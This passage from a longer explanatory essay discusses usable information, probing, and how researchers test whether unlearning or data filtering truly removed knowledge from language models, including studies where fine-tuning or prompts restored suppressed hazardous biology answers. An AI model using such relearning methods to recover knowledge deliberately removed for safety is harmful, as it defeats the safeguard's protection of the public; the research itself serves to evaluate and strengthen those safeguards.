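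Suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive. Without reading a review, the observer needs 1 bit to encode whether it is positive. If the best available model needs 0.2 bits on average after reading it, the text contains 0.8 bits of usable information. If somebody encrypts the reviews, the model does no better than guessing, and the usable information falls to zero. Decrypting them restores the 0.8 bits, and the Shannon information stays the same throughout.

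By the data processing inequality, no computation on X can increase its Shannon information about Y. An observer with unlimited computation could do the processing itself, so it can predict from the original anything that can be predicted from the processed version. A limited observer can't always do this, so processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that it isn't one, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality still holds for Shannon information, and usable information equals Shannon information when V contains every possible predictor.

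Usable information also depends on direction. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but no known method lets it quickly recover them from the product. The primes therefore contain a lot of usable information about their product, while the product contains hardly any about the primes.

Recent work stresses that usable information depends on the observer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it an "observer-relative" generalisation of Shannon's measure. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that how much a learner can use depends on the learner's own inductive biases as well as on the representation. With the scientific model, a person who can only write prompts is one observer, and a person who can also fine-tune all of the weights is another. The two could get different amounts of understanding of people from the same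 model, and on the third view neither amount is the true one.

The measure can't replace learning speed, however, because it assumes that the observer has already found the best predictor in the family, no matter how many examples that took. It limits the observer's computation but not the data, whereas codelength adds up the information the learner needs from each label as it learns.

Estimating usable information also takes data. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of the estimate, with one term for the complexity of the family and another that depends mainly on the number of examples. Suppose that no label takes more than 3 bits to encode. With forty examples and 90% confidence, the second term alone is 2.3 bits, which is more than the 1 bit of usable information that a label with two possible values can contain at most. Lowering that term to 0.1 bits would take about 21,600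 examples. The real error is probably much smaller than the limit, but forty examples would still give a poor estimate.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, apply the idea to single examples. They fine-tune one copy of a model on inputs and labels, and a second on the labels with blank inputs. The pointwise usable information of a new example is the number of bits that its input saves in encoding its label. If the second copy gives the correct label a probability of 50% and the first gives it 90%, the input saves 0.85 bits. If the first gives it 10%, the figure is −2.3 bits, which means the input made the prediction worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences in a grammar test had wrong labels.

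"Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information" defines difficulty for a given model as low usable information. Different models largely agreed about which examples were difficult in one set of sentence pairs, with correlations above 0.80, but the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65 on a grammar test. Difficulty therefore depends on both the example and the model.

### The argument about ease of extraction

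*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* uses the data processing inequality to question the search for knowledge in a model's internal states. Its argument goes like this:

1. A model computes its internal states from the sentence it is reading, so the states can hold no more Shannon information about, say, parts of speech than the sentence does.
2. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same states, so an observer with unlimited computation could recover the sentence from the states.
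3. The states therefore hold no less information about parts of speech than the sentence does.

If the amounts are always equal, a researcher who finds information about parts of speech in the states has discovered nothing about the model. The paper concludes that Hewitt and Liang posed a false choice when they asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has learned the task. A probe can reveal only one thing about the model, which is how easily the information can be extracted. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise explain that researchers study "easy-to-access" information because a language model's internal states preserve everything in its input.

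*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* shows in its own experiments how hard it is to measure what a representation contains without also measuring how easily a probe learns to extract it. The paper compares BERT, a language model from 2018, with fastText, which represents a word the same way wherever it occurs. BERT's states identify the word and also reflect its context, so a perfect probe would never find less information in them than in fastText's representations. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT. In Basque, for example, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about each tag remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. The paper attributes these impossible results to the limited data used to train the probes.

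The argument is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion about knowledge than it seems to. Shannon information assumes an observer who already knows how sentences and labels are related, which is what a learner has to find out. An observer who knew everything about human conduct would get as much information from a description of the man with the wallet as from the model's internal states while it reads the description. This would be true whether or not the model understands people. The model's weights can also hold facts that are not in the description, and the argument doesn't show that such facts are inseparable from ease of learning.

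### Knowledge as prior probability

A better formal version of the third view uses probabilities to describe what a model brings to a task in its weights. Suppose a task follows one of 1,024 rules, each of which gives a definite yes or no to every question. A learner that starts with equal belief in every rule gives each a probability of 1/1,024 and needs 10 bits of information from the labels to identify the correct one. A learner that starts with a probability of 1/2 on the correct rule needs only 1 bit.

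As in the simple-task problem, the total depends on the weight that the learner gave the correct rule at the start. Once the labels have eliminated every other rule, it comes to

bits needed = −log₂ (initial probability of the correct rule)

A learner that gives the correct rule an initial probability of 1/64 therefore needs 6 bits to learn it. At 1/8 it needs 3 bits, at 90% it needs 0.15 bits, and if it is already certain of the rule it needs none. Knowledge and ease of learning lie on one scale here, with no obvious point where knowledge begins.

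Judging by its answers, we might say that the learner with half its belief on the correct rule knows that rule, rather than merely favours it. If the other rules split evenly on each question, the learner gives the correct answer a probability of 75% before it has seen any labels. Its best guess is always right, so it would get full marks on a test that scored only best guesses.

But it matters how the learner came to favour the rule. Suppose the rule is "people do whatever takes less effort". One learner favours it because it has read thousands of reports of people doing so, and another because its designers gave more weight to short rules. Both need one more bit to learn the rule. But the second learner was lucky, because it would have favoured the rule just as strongly even if people preferred hard work. Most of us would say that only the first learner knew something about people.

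A supporter of the third view can reply that the two learners differ only in their history and can do exactly the same things now. That is a good reply if the developer wants to know how dangerous the model is, but it doesn't help determine whether the filter worked, which depends on the model's history.

Donoway and colleagues deny that excess description length (EDL) measures "knowledge" in any philosophical sense, since a model might absorb enough information to predict the labels without meaningfully representing the concepts behind them. They still treat elicitation and teaching as different processes. They suggest that a pretrained model "contains" an ability (their quotation marks) if the correct rule is among the model's small set of candidates. They don't say how small the set must be, so the difference between containing an ability and being able to learn it easily remains a matter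 of degree.

The superficial alignment hypothesis also lacks a clear threshold. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short a program must be, and how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

### Whether knowledge is specific

People who want to separate knowledge from learning ability can answer that knowledge is specific. Someone who knows French will learn to translate French menus quickly, but her French won't help her learn chess. A good general learner would make fast progress with both. By this criterion, a model already had knowledge of a task if it learns that task quickly but learns equally difficult tasks at an ordinary speed, whereas a model that learns all of them quickly is just good at learning. Leibniz's marble is specific in this way because its veins suit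 a figure of Hercules better than other figures.

By this standard, the boy's progress in Plato's *Meno* is poor evidence that he already knew geometry in particular. In the 1924 translation, Socrates says that the boy can do the same with all of geometry and "every branch of knowledge", and he means this to strengthen his case. But if the boy would learn everything equally fast, his progress with the square is only what we would expect from an able boy with a patient questioner.

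The 1,024 rules make the criterion exact. A learner's initial probabilities must add up to 1, so the learner can't favour some rules without making others less probable. In the table, rule R is one of a family of 32 similar rules, and each figure is the number of bits the learner needs to identify a rule if that rule is correct.

| How the learner spreads its initial belief | Rule R | Another rule in R's family | A rule outside the family |
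|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 1,024 rules | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half on R, the rest evenly over the others | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Half evenly over the family of 32, half over the rest | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| A quarter on R, a quarter over the rest of the family, half outside it | 2 | 7 | 11 |

The second learner has the kind of advantage that people call knowledge. It saves 9 bits on R and pays an extra bit on everything else. The third has a smaller advantage on each of 32 rules. If most of the tasks that anyone sets happen to come from this family, the third learner will look like a good general learner, as Harlow's monkeys did on problems where food stayed with one object. In this model, knowledge and general ability are both ways of favouring some rules over others, and they differ in how many rules the learner favours. The fourth learner has some of each. (Outside this model, a better training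 procedure can also make a learner faster at everything, simply by wasting less of what the labels contain.)

Defenders of the distinction who use this criterion have to concede that a single learning curve can't show whether an advantage is specific, so they also need curves for other tasks of equal difficulty. The 1,024 rules are equally difficult only because the first learner treats them all alike, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that what is difficult can differ considerably between real models. Defenders therefore have to choose a learner to set the standard of difficulty, preferably a comparison model that was never trained on the knowledge in question.

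The criterion can also miss knowledge that is there. Someone who had studied every branch of knowledge would relearn all of them quickly, and would look just like a person with a gift for learning. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* makes a related complaint about selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's measure, which marks a probe down for doing well on arbitrary word tags. The paper argues that choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising is a large part of knowing a language, most obviously in learning words. Specificity therefore supports a claim of knowledge more strongly than a lack of specificity counts against one.

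Specificity doesn't draw a sharp line between knowing a rule and learning it easily either, because a learner can favour one rule, a few, or thousands. The third view is right that there are cases in between, but the extremes still differ greatly. If one learner saves 9 bits on a single rule and another saves a little on every rule that people are likely to set, it is reasonable to say that the first knows the rule and the second learns well.

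The scientific model may well be one of the cases in between. Training on text about ants and rats could have led it to favour rules on which living things save effort and avoid harm, which would make people easier for it to learn about too. The forty descriptions would take the same number of bits to encode whether we called this partial knowledge of people or a talent for learning about animals. The developer's filter could not have removed this advantage without also removing much of the biology.

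## Whether the training examples could have supplied the answer

The forty descriptions are examples of the kind of thing the test asks about, so if the scientific model is a good learner, it could have learned from them whatever rule it later applied. But even a perfect learner couldn't work out some facts from other facts of the same kind. For example, the birth years of forty strangers don't reveal the birth year of a forty-first, so a model that trains on the forty and can then give the forty-first must have got that year from somewhere else.

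The held-out test uses facts like these:

1. A researcher collects facts that a model may have in its weights, none of which gives away any other.
2. She divides them at random into a training set and a held-out set.
3. She fine-tunes the model on the training set.
4. She asks the model for the held-out facts.

If the model failed on the held-out facts before fine-tuning and gets them right afterwards, the training examples did not teach it those facts. The examples can only have made the model more likely to give facts it already had.

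Here the training and test examples must have no rule in common that the model could learn from one set and apply to the other. This differs from ordinary testing on held-out examples, where researchers usually hope that such a rule will carry over. Without a shared rule, neither the number of training examples nor the speed of learning matters. The researcher can train on hundreds of facts for as long as she likes, and she no longer has to argue that the examples were too few to teach the model the task.

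### Recovery in small networks

The idea goes back to small neural networks of the 1980s. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a network on 100 associations between random strings of ten binary digits. Once the network had learned all 100 perfectly, they trained it on five new associations, which damaged its memory of the old ones. They then retrained it on 50 of the old associations and measured its errors on the other 50. In studies of savings in human memory, people relearn the items they have forgotten, but this network was not retrained on the other 50. Even so, early in retraining, its performance on them improved very nearly as much as its performance on the 50 it was retrained on. The result was much the same when Hinton and Plaut retrained it on only 10.

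The explanation is that the network stores every association in the same weights. Later learning moves the weights away from the values that suited all 100, and retraining on some of the associations pushes all the weights back towards those values. (Each connection in this network had a second, temporary weight, but Hinton and Plaut note that their analysis applies equally well without it.)

Retraining a network on one association can partly restore another, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to answer 5 to the input (1, 1) and 2 to the input (1, 0). Its weights must be 2 and 3. If later learning shifts them to 3 and 5, the outputs become 8 and 3, which are wrong by 3 and 1. Retraining on the first association lowers both weights equally until they reach 1.5 and 3.5, where the first output is 5 again. The second output is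 now 1.5, so its error has fallen from 1 to 0.5 without any retraining on the second association.

If the shift had instead moved the weights to 3 and 1, the same retraining would have increased the second error from 1 to 1.5. But retraining reduces that error after most of the possible shifts. Hinton and Plaut calculated the average effect of random shifts for a simple network whose inputs are zeros and ones. If the network has learned 100 associations and retrains on 50, each of the others at first improves about 94% as much as a retrained one. Their formula gives 77% if it retrains on 10.

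Stone and Jupp (2007) proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* that this kind of recovery is more likely than not in any linear network, and that it becomes almost certain as the network grows if the number of associations grows in proportion. They stress that the effect differs from ordinary generalisation because the associations can be unrelated, as long as the same weights store them. For example, if the same neurons stored French and unicycling, someone who had forgotten both might improve her French by relearning to unicycle. They also proved that relearning some old associations restores the others more, on average, than learning new ones of the same kind does.

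On their assumptions, relearning removes this share of the average squared error on the other associations:

share removed = number of associations relearned ÷ number of weights

A network with 100 weights that relearns 50 associations removes half of the error on the rest. One with 1,000 weights that relearns 90 removes only 9%. By the same formula, relearning a few hundred facts in a language model with billions of weights would restore almost nothing else. But the formula assumes that forgetting moved the weights in a random direction. If the weights instead decay towards zero, relearning some associations makes the others worse, as Stone and Jupp (2008) proved in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*. Training a model to suppress a whole subject probably changes how it handles all the facts in that subject at once, so training that reverses the change for some of the facts may also reverse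 it for the rest.

### Facts removed from language models

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. A model may fail every question on the subject afterwards and still have latent knowledge of it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses held-out facts to look for such knowledge. Under its strict standard, a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the year been 1949.

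Deeb and Roger used four sets of multiple-choice questions, and tried to secure independence in a different way for each:

- Years asks when various events of the twentieth century happened.
- MMLU spans subjects that Deeb and Roger grouped into ten categories with little in common. They trained and tested on different categories.
- WMDP-Deduped comes from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. They removed questions that required a skill, along with any that closely resembled another, which left 785 of 3,260.
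- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years. No model could have known these, so they first fine-tuned the model on them.

They unlearned the facts in Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, by three methods. One lowers the probability that the model gives to the facts, another disrupts its internal states when it reads about the subject, and the third trains it on wrong answers. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on 628 of the questions and tested it on 157 others. Their measure of success was

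recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For the three sets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. For Random Birthdays, it was high with the method that disrupts internal states but below 35% with the other two. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning run are less deeply ingrained in the model and easier to remove.

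The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one recovered to 53%, the rate would be 88%. But each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Measured from that baseline, the recovered share is (53 − 25) ÷ (60 − 25), or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge. The correction matters more for the birthdays, where the original model had trained on the answers. If it answered nearly all the questions correctly, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so a rate below 35% may mean that almost no knowledge was recovered.

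Random Birthdays was also the one set on which Deeb and Roger could check independence directly. They applied the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it scored at best 31.2% on the held-out ones. That is 6.2 points above the 25% expected from guessing, which is close to the margin of error of about 5.5 points that they calculate for such scores. They also tried several learning rates and kept the best result, which tends to raise a score a little even when there is nothing to learn.

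Such a test can be fragile. An early version of the set accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birth years, and with that version the birthdays did come back after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods. It isn't clear why the duplicates mattered so much, since a second, different year for the same name would seem to reveal little.

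The researchers had no such check for the facts from pretraining, because Llama 3 had already been trained on text about them. The independence of these facts depends on how the questions were chosen. One question in Years asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. Even if no other question mentions him, a model that still knows Franco died in 1975 could work out the answer after unlearning had removed it. The held-out facts therefore have to be independent of both the training set and everything else the model still knows.

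Deeb and Roger also tested the method on a model that certainly held the facts. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then hid some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the first half unchanged. The model still had to give other birthdays correctly, which should have made the hidden ones harder to recover as a group. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them quickly raised its accuracy on the rest to 83%.

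### Clues in the questions

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on some questions can improve its accuracy on held-out ones, even when it never knew the facts being tested. For *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, they generated ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 fictional authors in a benchmark called TOFU. Phi-1.5, a small language model, was released before TOFU, so its training data can't have included them. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on others rose significantly.

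The questions must have contained clues, or at least have taught the model how to take the test. Feng and colleagues blame spurious correlations without identifying them. One possible example is a question in the original TOFU that asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The answer is Kuwait City, and fine-tuning could teach a model to use hints like this in a name. Feng and colleagues also describe the questions as about distinct people, but there are ten questions for each author. Unless they kept each author's questions together, Phi-1.5 could have trained on one fact about an author and then been tested on a related one.

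Even a list of years can help a model guess the answer. Suppose someone invents three wrong years for each question, each as likely to fall before the right year as after it. The right year will then be one of the two middle years three times out of four. A model that learned to pick one of the middle years at random would score 37.5% without knowing any history.

The possibility that the training examples contained clues to the answers is a serious objection to Deeb and Roger's results for facts from pretraining, because they couldn't test those questions on a model that lacked the knowledge. But fine-tuning brought accuracy back close to its original level, and the clues would have to be very strong to explain all of that recovery. There is no reason to expect a model relying on clues alone to reach that level unless most of the original model's score also came from those clues.

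Feng and colleagues also cite a result from Łucki and colleagues (2024) that is hard to explain by clues. After unlearning, a model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. Training it on five examples from material it was supposed to keep raised the score to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. For clues to explain this, the five examples would have had to reveal one that worked on hundreds of questions and happened to bring the model almost exactly to its old score.

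The scoring method can also change the result. Researchers can check which letter the model picks, or compare the probabilities it gives to the text of each option. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models, accuracy by letter tended to return to its original level, but accuracy by text did not, especially after one of the two unlearning methods. A model that had fully regained a fact should be able to use it in both forms. Recovery by letter alone may therefore come from clues in the options, although the fine-tuning may also have lifted the suppression only for answers by letter.

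### Minimal information injection

Feng and colleagues propose that a test of unlearning should not put new information into the model, a rule they call minimal information injection. Since any training or prompting adds some information, they recommend that researchers set an injection budget, which limits how much a test may add, and state how they measured it.

They apply this idea to a 100-token prompt that Łucki and colleagues placed before each of WMDP's biology questions. With the prompt, an unlearned model chose the right option for nearly 55% of about 1,300 questions. Feng and colleagues compare the information in those answers with the information that the prompt could hold, given a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens:

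bits in the answers ≈ 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430

bits in the prompt ≈ 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500

The prompt has room for the answers, so one argument is that it may have supplied them instead of bringing out what the model already knew.

The first figure is too high, because guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right. Suppose the prompt contained the answers to 520 of the questions and the model guessed the other 780. It would get 520 + 195 = 715 right, which is 55%, and the 520 answers take only 1,040 bits. A more efficient code could manage with even less. According to a standard result in information theory, the fewest bits per question that can bring accuracy up to a, when there are K equally likely options, is

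bits per question = log₂ K − H(a) − (1 − a) × log₂ (K − 1)

where H(a) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event that has probability a. For four options and 55% accuracy this comes to 2 − 0.993 − 0.713 = 0.294 bits, or about 380 bits for all 1,300 questions. (For 25% accuracy it comes to zero, as it should.) A language model probably couldn't decode so compact a message, but in principle the prompt has room for about four times what it needs.

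Correcting for guessing makes the argument about room stronger. But a prompt with room for the answers need not contain them. A random string of 100 tokens also takes 1,500 bits to write down, yet it contains no biology. Łucki and colleagues produced their prompt with fewer than ten sample questions, whose answers contain less than 20 bits. The prompt could help with the other 1,290 or so only if the questions shared some regularity, the models used to produce the prompt supplied the answers, or the unlearned model still had the knowledge.

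Feng and colleagues offer some evidence that a model used to produce a prompt can supply answers through it. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the test questions until it overfitted, then used that copy and seven of the questions to produce a prompt. An ordinary copy of the model scored 53.8% with the prompt and 39.9% without it. The prompt may have carried over answers from the overfitted copy, but it may also have helped the ordinary copy make better use of what it had already learned. Testing a prompt produced from a model that had never seen the test would help separate these explanations.

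A limit on the total number of bits in the training data would also reject sound tests. The 628 training answers in Deeb and Roger's experiment contain 1,256 bits, four times as many as the 157 held-out answers. If the facts are independent, none of the training bits help answer the held-out questions. The limit should apply only to information about the held-out answers. Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5 measures that information much more directly than their count of bits does, because any improvement in a model that never had the facts must come from the test itself.

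### What brings the facts back

Researchers call it benign relearning when a model recovers forgotten material after fine-tuning on harmless data that don't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that data on the same topic have much less of an advantage in causing this than BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, had suggested. BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models had received more training than others by the time of the test. Most of the advantage disappeared when the 2026 paper repeated the comparison with equal amounts of training and recorded the best score each model reached along the way. In one case, meaningless filler text brought back answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as passages about him did, even though the filler can't have taught the model anything about him.

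Yoon and colleagues then compared the effects of topic and sentence form in the training examples. They started with a model that had learned about all 200 TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test asked for each of these ten authors' full names, given details such as a place and date of birth. One training set contained other questions about the same ten authors. Another contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. Training on the second set restored the forgotten names consistently better. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, the first set restored none of the names even with long training, while the second needed only a few updates.

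The result is good evidence that the names were still in the weights. The first set contained the missing names, often beside details the test mentioned, yet the model learned less from it than from a set about other people. Guessing can't explain the result either, because an answer counted only if it contained the author's exact full name.

The answers may have returned because unlearning had suppressed their stock phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the names themselves. Yoon and colleagues found this difference by examining the phrases and names separately. Training on similar sentences restored the phrases, and the names then returned too. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning them, the model forgot the names faster, and after 50 steps of unlearning, training on similar sentences no longer brought them back.

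Yoon and colleagues conclude that sentence form matters more than topic. Their comparison on TOFU supports this, but the successful training set matched the test in both its wording and the kind of fact it asked for. The model may have relearned to give authors' names as well as to use a certain sentence. The evidence from BLUR is weaker because the three Harry Potter datasets scored between 0.177 and 0.189 for similarity of form, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that range is too narrow to explain much.

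In a very small network, researchers can examine the weights directly. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to detect whether an input satisfied any of several clauses, such as "digits 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all 1". They erased one clause and then trained each network further, either on that clause alone or only on the others. They counted a network as recovered once it detected at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied the erased clause.

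Three methods were used to erase clauses. Gradient ascent raises the network's loss on the clause. The task vector method finds the change in weights that would strengthen the clause and subtracts that change. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only data without the clause.

| Method of erasure | Median epochs to recover, training on the erased clause | Networks that recovered within 60 epochs, training only on other clauses |
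|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 17 | 0% |

The new networks, which had never learned the clause, serve as a comparison. They learned it in 17 epochs (passes through the data), only about twice as many as the others took to relearn it, so speed alone might not show which networks had once known it. Training on the other clauses separated the two groups far more clearly. However, the new networks also failed to recover when they trained on all the clauses together, including the erased one, so they may have been worse at adding a clause to what they knew.

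Kodama and colleagues also compared how the weights moved during erasure and during recovery. After task vector erasure, over 90% of the recovery movement on average was along the same line as the erasure movement, even when the networks trained only on unrelated clauses. Random movement would average about 42% for a clause of four digits. Kodama and colleagues take this as evidence that training on unrelated clauses reverses the erasure rather than merely disturbing it. Hinton and Plaut explained recovery in much the same way in 1987.

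### Conditions for a sound test

For a held-out test to show that a model already had the facts, it needs to meet several conditions:

1. No held-out fact follows from the training facts, even in combination with everything else the model knows. Arbitrary facts are safest, and all the questions about one person or event belong in the same set.
2. The wrong options give no clue to the right one. In a test of birth years, for instance, every year could appear equally often as a right and as a wrong answer. Asking for the year without any options would be safer still.
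3. A comparison model that never had the facts goes through the same training and still does no better than guessing.
4. A model that has the facts but hides them recovers them under the same training. Without this check, a failure to recover would be hard to interpret.
5. The score makes allowance for guessing, and the result holds for more than one form of answer. The researcher chooses the learning rate and the length of training on questions that don't count towards the final score.

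These conditions suit separate facts much better than general abilities. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that such a test would be hard to build for programming, because practice on some problems helps with others. The developer of the scientific model has the same difficulty. If she fine-tuned it on the dates of some battles and it then gave the correct dates of others, some history would have slipped through the filter. But a model might understand people well without knowing the dates of battles. The forty descriptions test that understanding more directly, but they can't meet the first condition, because what one person does with a lost wallet helps predict what another will do. She therefore still needs a comparison model.

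## How fast a model without the knowledge would have learned

The scientific model needed forty descriptions to become good at predicting people. Whether that is a small number depends on how many a similar model would have needed if it had never read anything about people. A researcher can estimate that number with a comparison model, which ideally would differ from the model under test only in lacking that knowledge. In practice the two models always differ in other ways too, and those differences depend on how the researcher obtains the comparison model.

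| Comparison model | What stays the same | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | Architecture, size, fine-tuning examples and procedure | Knowledge of language, general learning ability, the scale of the weights |
| A model retrained without the relevant data, when the researcher knows exactly which data those are | All of the above, and the rest of the pretraining data | The amount of training, and any general skills that the omitted data taught |
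| A model trained on ordinary text after a filter has removed the subject | Nearly the same as for retraining | The same again, plus whatever the filter missed or removed by mistake |

A network with random weights takes almost no compute to create, but it has neither the knowledge nor any earlier training that would help it learn. Hernandez and colleagues' comparison had this problem. If the scientific model learned faster than such a network, the developer could conclude only that the model had learned something useful from millions of scientific papers.

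A model retrained without the knowledge can still read and has had practice in learning. But if a tenth of the training text is about people and the developer drops it, the model also gets a tenth less practice in grammar, arithmetic and everything else the dropped text teaches. Replacing it with other text keeps the amount equal but gives the model extra practice in other subjects.

### Models that behave alike and learn at different speeds

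In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built small models whose training data they controlled completely. One model, with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Another with the same architecture trained only on the English. They call this second model an oracle, meaning a model that never trained on the unwanted material, in this case Korean. They also built an arithmetic pair, in which one model trained on all four operations and the oracle trained only on addition and subtraction, with extra English text replacing the multiplication and division.

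They then fine-tuned the model that knew Korean until its output probabilities nearly matched the oracle's on both Korean and English text. They gave the same training to a network with random weights. All three models now behaved nearly identically, although only one had ever learned to predict Korean. Finally, they fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps.

The model that had once known Korean relearned it significantly faster than the oracle learned it, while the network that had started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic, and at every learning rate they tried.

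This is strong evidence that learning speed can reveal knowledge that a model's answers don't show, because a tester who saw only the answers could hardly have told the three models apart. However, the faster model had trained on two languages and seen twice as many tokens as the oracle, so it might have been quicker at learning any further language. Fine-tuning all three models on a third language would test this. The arithmetic pair is less open to this objection, because both models trained for the same number of steps.

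In another experiment, Lee and colleagues damaged a model's weights to varying degrees before training it to behave as it had before:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the scale of the noise. Models relearned more slowly as α increased, as we would expect if the old weights had made relearning fast.

### Models trained on filtered text

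Korean text is easy to separate from English, but most subjects also come up in text about other things. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning a hazardous branch of biology. Their filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice to reach 550 billion tokens, the same total as the ordinary model.

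O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the withheld subject, over 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models remained substantially resistant to learning it throughout. They also report that a few hundred steps or fewer can undo existing methods of suppressing a subject a model has already learned, so filtering withstood more than ten times as much training.

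They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The models whose biology knowledge had been suppressed quickly regained it, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. The Wikipedia text can't have taught the models biology, so the suppressed models still had the knowledge, and the filtered ones apparently did not.

The filtered models scored no lower on other subjects, and they did well on questions about the withheld subject when given a passage containing the answer. This is some evidence that losing so many documents had not made them worse at learning in general. But finding an answer in a passage is not the same as learning from fine-tuning, so a better check would be to fine-tune both kinds of model on another subject new to both.

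*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such a check. Protein language models train on the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of text. One model was pretrained without a certain group of proteins and another on the full data. Both then received the same fine-tuning on data that included the withheld group. The score was a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect.

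On the withheld proteins, the unfiltered model led by 0.116 before fine-tuning and by 0.063 afterwards. On other proteins it led by only 0.010 afterwards, which could easily be chance. The filtered model was therefore behind mainly on the proteins it had missed, and doesn't seem to have been a worse learner in general. It is less clear whether the final gap of 0.063 is real, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.033 to 0.097 but its p-value is 0.12 after correction for multiple comparisons. When the filtered model first trained on the withheld proteins, no measurable gap remained.

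Scores in these experiments can rise even when a model hasn't learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues started from a standard test on which always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Scores still often rose when they fine-tuned filtered models on documents with deliberately false information about the subject. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions.

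A model can also lack knowledge of a subject because its training text predates it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" trained on web text with the same architecture and amount of computation. They gave several such pairs a few example programs in the prompt, without fine-tuning, and asked for new ones. The models trained only on old text did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly with scale. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. For instance, one model undid a cipher that moves each letter five places forward by changing a plus sign in an example to a minus sign.

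A model that had never read about digital computers learned a little programming from a few examples, but its twin could do much more. It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from knowledge of programming, because old books have to go through text recognition, which makes mistakes. In separate tests, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the raw output of text recognition learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

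### Known and unknown facts in one model

Researchers can compare how fast one model learns different things instead of building a second model. This holds general learning ability fixed, as Groninger and Groninger's comparison of old and shuffled pairs did.

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, made an early comparison of this kind with language models. In one task, the model filled in a blank with "younger" or "older" in a sentence comparing, for example, a 21-year-old with a 35-year-old speaker. They trained each model on between 62 and 4,000 examples and averaged its accuracy over the learning curve, giving more weight to the smaller training sets. Then they removed nearly all the language, so that the model saw only two ages with a blank between them and had to answer "ya" or "blah".

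RoBERTa-L averaged 98% on the full sentences and did no better than chance without the language. BERT-WWM averaged 82% on the full sentences and lost only about 15 points without the language. Both eventually reached 100% on the full sentences, so their best scores would not have distinguished them. Talmor and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa-L had learned the skill during pretraining, while BERT-WWM had partly learned it during fine-tuning. In this case, the models' accuracy before any fine-tuning independently supported the conclusion. RoBERTa-L answered 98% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% for BERT-WWM.

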